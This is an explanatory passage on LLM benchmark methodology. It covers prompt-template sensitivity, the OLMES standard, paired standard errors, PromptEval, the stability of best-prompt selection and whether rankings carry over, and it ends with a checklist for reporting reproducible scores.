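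Three of the review's eight recommendations directly concern prompts and scoring. Designers should measure how much the required answer format affects scores, and check that their method for extracting answers works. They should include variations of the same question, since exams written for people rarely repeat a question in different words. They should also report uncertainty with every main score. Bean and colleagues accept that some of this may require too many resources, and ask designers to explain each item they skip.

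### One documented setup for every model

Published scores for the same models can differ enough to change how the models compare. Gu and colleagues collected examples of such differences on the science test ARC-Challenge. Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B scored about the same on the Open LLM Leaderboard (59.4% and 60.2%), but in Meta's documentation they scored 67.6% and 78.6%. The leaderboard scored the text of each answer option separately, whereas Meta listed the options in the prompt and scored the answer letters.

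Their standard, OLMES, removes such differences by fixing the setup. It specifies the layout, the correction for answer length, five hand-picked examples for each test with the correct letters spread evenly among them, and the random seed that selects the questions. Only the scoring method can vary between models. OLMES scores each model both by the letter it chooses and by the text of the options, then uses the better result, because weak models often can't connect an option to its letter. Falcon-7B, for example, scored 26.0% on the science test OpenBookQA when it had to choose a letter, about the same as guessing, but 55.2% under OLMES, which used the text of the options.

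For written answers, the setup must also include the rules for extracting and grading them. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompt templates, the search patterns that extract multiple-choice answers, the instructions for its LLM judges and a history of changes to its index. It also states how many times it runs each test, such as once for its 3,000-question knowledge test and five times for a set of 40 difficult science problems.

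If a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, as in Miller's example, the standard error is 0.9 points for the knowledge score and 5.4 points for the science score, even after five runs of the science test. However, the knowledge test's questions are private, so developers can't train on them and outsiders can't repeat the test.

Using a single setup takes the least computation and lets other people check the result, but the template may suit some models better than others. Sclar and colleagues found that a change of layout reversed the ranking of two Llama models. Once a standard becomes popular, developers can also train their models on its format.

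### Comparing two models on the same questions

Even with an identical setup, one model can lead another by luck. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the two models' marks on each question. If dᵢ is model A's mark on question i minus model B's, and d̄ is the average of these differences over n questions, then

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / [n(n − 1)] ).

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions with these results:

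| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 650 | 70 |
| A wrong | 40 | 240 |

A scores 72.0% and B scores 69.0% on the same 1,000 questions. Treating the scores as independent gives the 3-point difference a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% interval from −1.0 to 7.0, so A's lead could be luck. A paired calculation uses the difference between A and B on each question. Only A is correct on 70 questions, only B is correct on 40, and they score the same on the other 890. Pairing reduces the standard error to 1.0 points and narrows the interval to about 1 to 5, so A is probably better on questions like these. An unpaired comparison would need nearly four times as many questions to be this precise.

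A paired comparison needs no further testing if the evaluator has kept the mark for every question. Outsiders can't make one from two published percentages, because the same percentages could come from models whose marks differ on 110 questions or on 500.

When an evaluator uses several templates, a model's marks on the same question are not independent, because a hard question tends to be hard in every template. The evaluator should first average each model's marks on each question over the templates, then take the difference between the two models' averages and apply the formula to these differences. With five templates and 1,000 questions, each model has 5,000 marks, but the formula uses only 1,000 differences.

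### Many templates and several ways to summarise them

Testing with several templates shows whether one model's lead over another depends on the template the evaluator chose. Suppose model A leads model B by 3 points with the usual template and by 1, −2, 4 and 0 points with four others. The average lead is 1.2 points. If the five templates are a random sample of those people might use, the 95% interval for the average runs from about −1.8 to 4.2. This interval leaves out the error from the choice of questions, which all the templates share, so the full uncertainty is larger.

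How an evaluator summarises the scores can decide which model comes out ahead. Here are two invented models tested with five templates:

| Model | Scores | Average | Median | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 79, 78, 77, 56 | 74 | 78 | 56 | 80 |
| B | 76, 75, 75, 75, 74 | 75 | 75 | 74 | 76 |

B has the higher mean and worst-case scores, and A has the higher median and best-case scores. The evaluator should read A's replies to the last template before reporting anything. If they are correct answers that the extraction rule missed, the low score does not measure A's knowledge, and the evaluator should fix the rule.

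If A's replies really are worse, the right summary depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Question | Summary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does better under these exact conditions? | Score with one fixed template | May not hold for other templates |
| How well will a model do with a typical prompt? | Average or median over many templates | Depends on which templates the evaluator includes |
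| How badly could an unlucky choice of prompt hurt? | Worst score or a low percentile | The worst score falls as the evaluator tries more templates |
| How much can the model do with a prompt that suits it? | Best score for each model | Rewards effort spent on searching |

A low percentile, such as the score that 95% of templates exceed, is usually better than the worst score, because it doesn't keep falling as templates are added. None of these summaries shows whether a model answers the same questions correctly each time. To show that, the evaluator also has to report how the marks for each question vary, for example by splitting the variance as Romanou and colleagues do.

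The main obstacle is cost. Running all of MMLU with 100 templates takes 1.4 million answers from each model. Polo and colleagues described a cheaper method, PromptEval, in 2024. Picture a table with a row for each template and a column for each question. PromptEval fills in only a small random selection of the cells, then estimates the rest. In its simplest form, it assumes that the chance of a correct answer to question j with template i is

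P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))),

where θᵢ measures how well the template works and βⱼ how hard the question is. With θ at 1, for instance, the model has a 73% chance on a question with β at 0 and a 50% chance on a harder one with β at 1.

Fitting this formula to the known cells corrects for luck in which questions each template gets, so a template with a high raw score from mostly easy questions would not get an equally high θ. The method can also use features of the templates, such as their wording, so that results from one template help to estimate results for similar ones. The method then fills the empty cells with the predicted chances and averages each row. The 100 averages form an estimated distribution, from which the evaluator can read the median or any percentile.

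Polo and colleagues found that they could accurately estimate the distribution of MMLU scores across 100 prompt templates with as many answers as two ordinary runs would take. That is about 280 questions per template, or 2% of MMLU. Raw averages from so few questions would be misleading. At 70% accuracy, each would have a standard error of 2.7 points, so the best and worst of 100 equally good templates would typically differ by about 14 points.

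Meincke and colleagues' results contradict the assumption in PromptEval's simplest formula that a better template helps on every question. PromptEval can still estimate how well a template works overall, but it predicts poorly which answers a new template would change.

### The best prompt for each model

Reporting each model's best score across prompts makes sense when evaluators want to know the limit of what a model can do, such as whether it could reveal a dangerous recipe. But the best score also depends on how hard the evaluator searched for a good prompt, so a comparison is unfair if a developer tries 100 prompts for its own model and only one for a competitor's.

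Part of the gain from searching for a better prompt is also luck, as it was in Sclar and colleagues' search for the best layout. An evaluator can remove this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. They can also make comparisons between models fairer by trying the same number of prompts on each.

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested how often a search for the best prompt finds the same winner. They wrote 20 prompts each for MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. For three small open models, they ranked the prompts on five random samples each of 50, 100 and 200 questions. The models always output their most probable token, so the variation came mainly from the samples of questions.

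| Model | Test | Rank correlation, 50 questions | Rank correlation, 200 questions | Different winners in five samples of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 0.67 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 0.28 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.91 | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini | MMLU | 0.48 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.56 | 0.86 | 4 |

Larger samples gave more similar rankings, but the best prompt still changed from sample to sample. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, each of the five samples of 200 questions had a different best prompt. Du and colleagues explain that poor prompts are easy to identify, which keeps the correlations between rankings fairly high, while several good prompts score too closely to separate. They write that rankings were more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but their figures show this only for Qwen2.5-7B.

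The GSM8K results may also reflect faults in the setup. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 23% to 35% on new samples with the prompts chosen for it, whereas Qwen3-8B, a later model of similar size, scored 93% in Faghih and colleagues' study. Some prompts may have cut the model's reasoning short or led it to give answers that the scoring program missed.

To make the choice more reliable, Du and colleagues subtract a penalty from each prompt's average score s̄ over K samples. If σ is the standard deviation of its scores, they choose the prompt with the highest value of

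s̄ − σ/√K.

A prompt that averages 70% over four samples with a standard deviation of 6 points gets a score of 67, and one that averages 69% with a standard deviation of 2 points gets 68, so the method chooses the second. The results don't show a clear benefit over choosing the prompt with the highest average. On samples not used to choose the prompt, the method scored higher in six of 18 comparisons, lower in four and the same in eight.

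One reason may be that σ includes variation shared by all the prompts as well as variation specific to each one. A sample of hard questions, for example, lowers every prompt's score without showing which prompt is better. Because all 20 prompts were tested on the same questions, a paired comparison between the leading prompts would remove this shared variation. If they still can't be told apart, choosing the wrong one loses little accuracy, but nobody should present the top-scoring prompt as the best way to prompt the model.

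### Can rankings survive when scores do not?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, an interview Quanta Magazine published in October 2026. He explains why in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The essay argues that the useful result of a benchmark is its ranking of models, because rankings often carry over to other data while scores do not.

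Hardt's best evidence comes from image recognition. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, mostly also did well on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matched ImageNet only in size, and trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* describes a similar result from Recht and colleagues, whose new, harder version of an existing test lowered scores but hardly changed the rankings. It adds that this proves only that rankings can survive such a change, and that training aimed at a benchmark can still distort them.

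Every model in those experiments learned from the same training data, but developers train language models on different collections of text. A weaker model may therefore rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. This should also reduce differences in how well models handle the format. After Su and colleagues trained a small Llama model on instructions, for example, changing the separator moved its MMLU score by only 1.2 points.

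Extra training has three disadvantages for tests of knowledge. It can teach the model which answers are common, as happened when researchers tuned prompts for BERT on training facts. It also changes the model, so the result describes the retrained model rather than the one its users get. Finally, an outside evaluator needs the model's parameters or a service that allows further training, whereas anyone with access to a model can try more templates.

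Experiments on language models support part of Hardt's argument. When Kostić and colleagues substituted synonyms, MMLU scores fell by 7.7 points on average, but the order of 23 models stayed almost the same. In the leaderboard dispute, however, a different evaluation program put Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA-65B. A high correlation across models of very different ability can also hide changes in the order of the best ones. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks no longer separated the top models well. They warn that the small remaining gaps may be no larger than the effects of prompts and other setup details. Rankings are therefore least reliable near the top.

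Hardt points out that if a benchmark orders models by their average rank on several tests, adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests and B beats A on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two weak models are added, which come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's average stays at 1.67. B moves ahead, although neither model's scores have changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this, but then a test with widely spread scores has more influence than one on which all the models score about the same.

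One well-scored template is enough to rank models whose scores are far apart. When the scores are close, evaluators need several templates and paired comparisons. Evaluators can't use a ranking to answer questions about a single model, such as how often it lies. The answers depend on the level of the score, which Hardt doesn't expect to carry over, so evaluators need evidence from many wordings.

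### What a published score should include

To reproduce a score, other people need the exact text and settings behind it. They also need the individual replies and marks, which let them try another scoring rule or make a paired comparison without paying to run the model again. If the questions are private, the evaluator can still release the marks under numbered question labels. A complete report would include:

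- the exact version of the model, the service that ran it and the date
- the version of the benchmark, the number of questions and how the evaluator selected them
- the full prompt, including the system message, the solved examples and their order, the spacing and any chat markup
- the temperature, reasoning effort, limit on reply length, tools and number of attempts at each question
- the scoring rule, with any correction for answer length, the extraction pattern, and the judge's version and instructions
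- the treatment of failed requests, cut-off replies, refusals and "I don't know"
- the number of prompts the evaluator tried for each model, how it chose among them and the scores of those it rejected
- the standard error of each score, the paired standard error of each comparison and the spread across templates
- the model's reply and mark for every question, with the code that produced the score.
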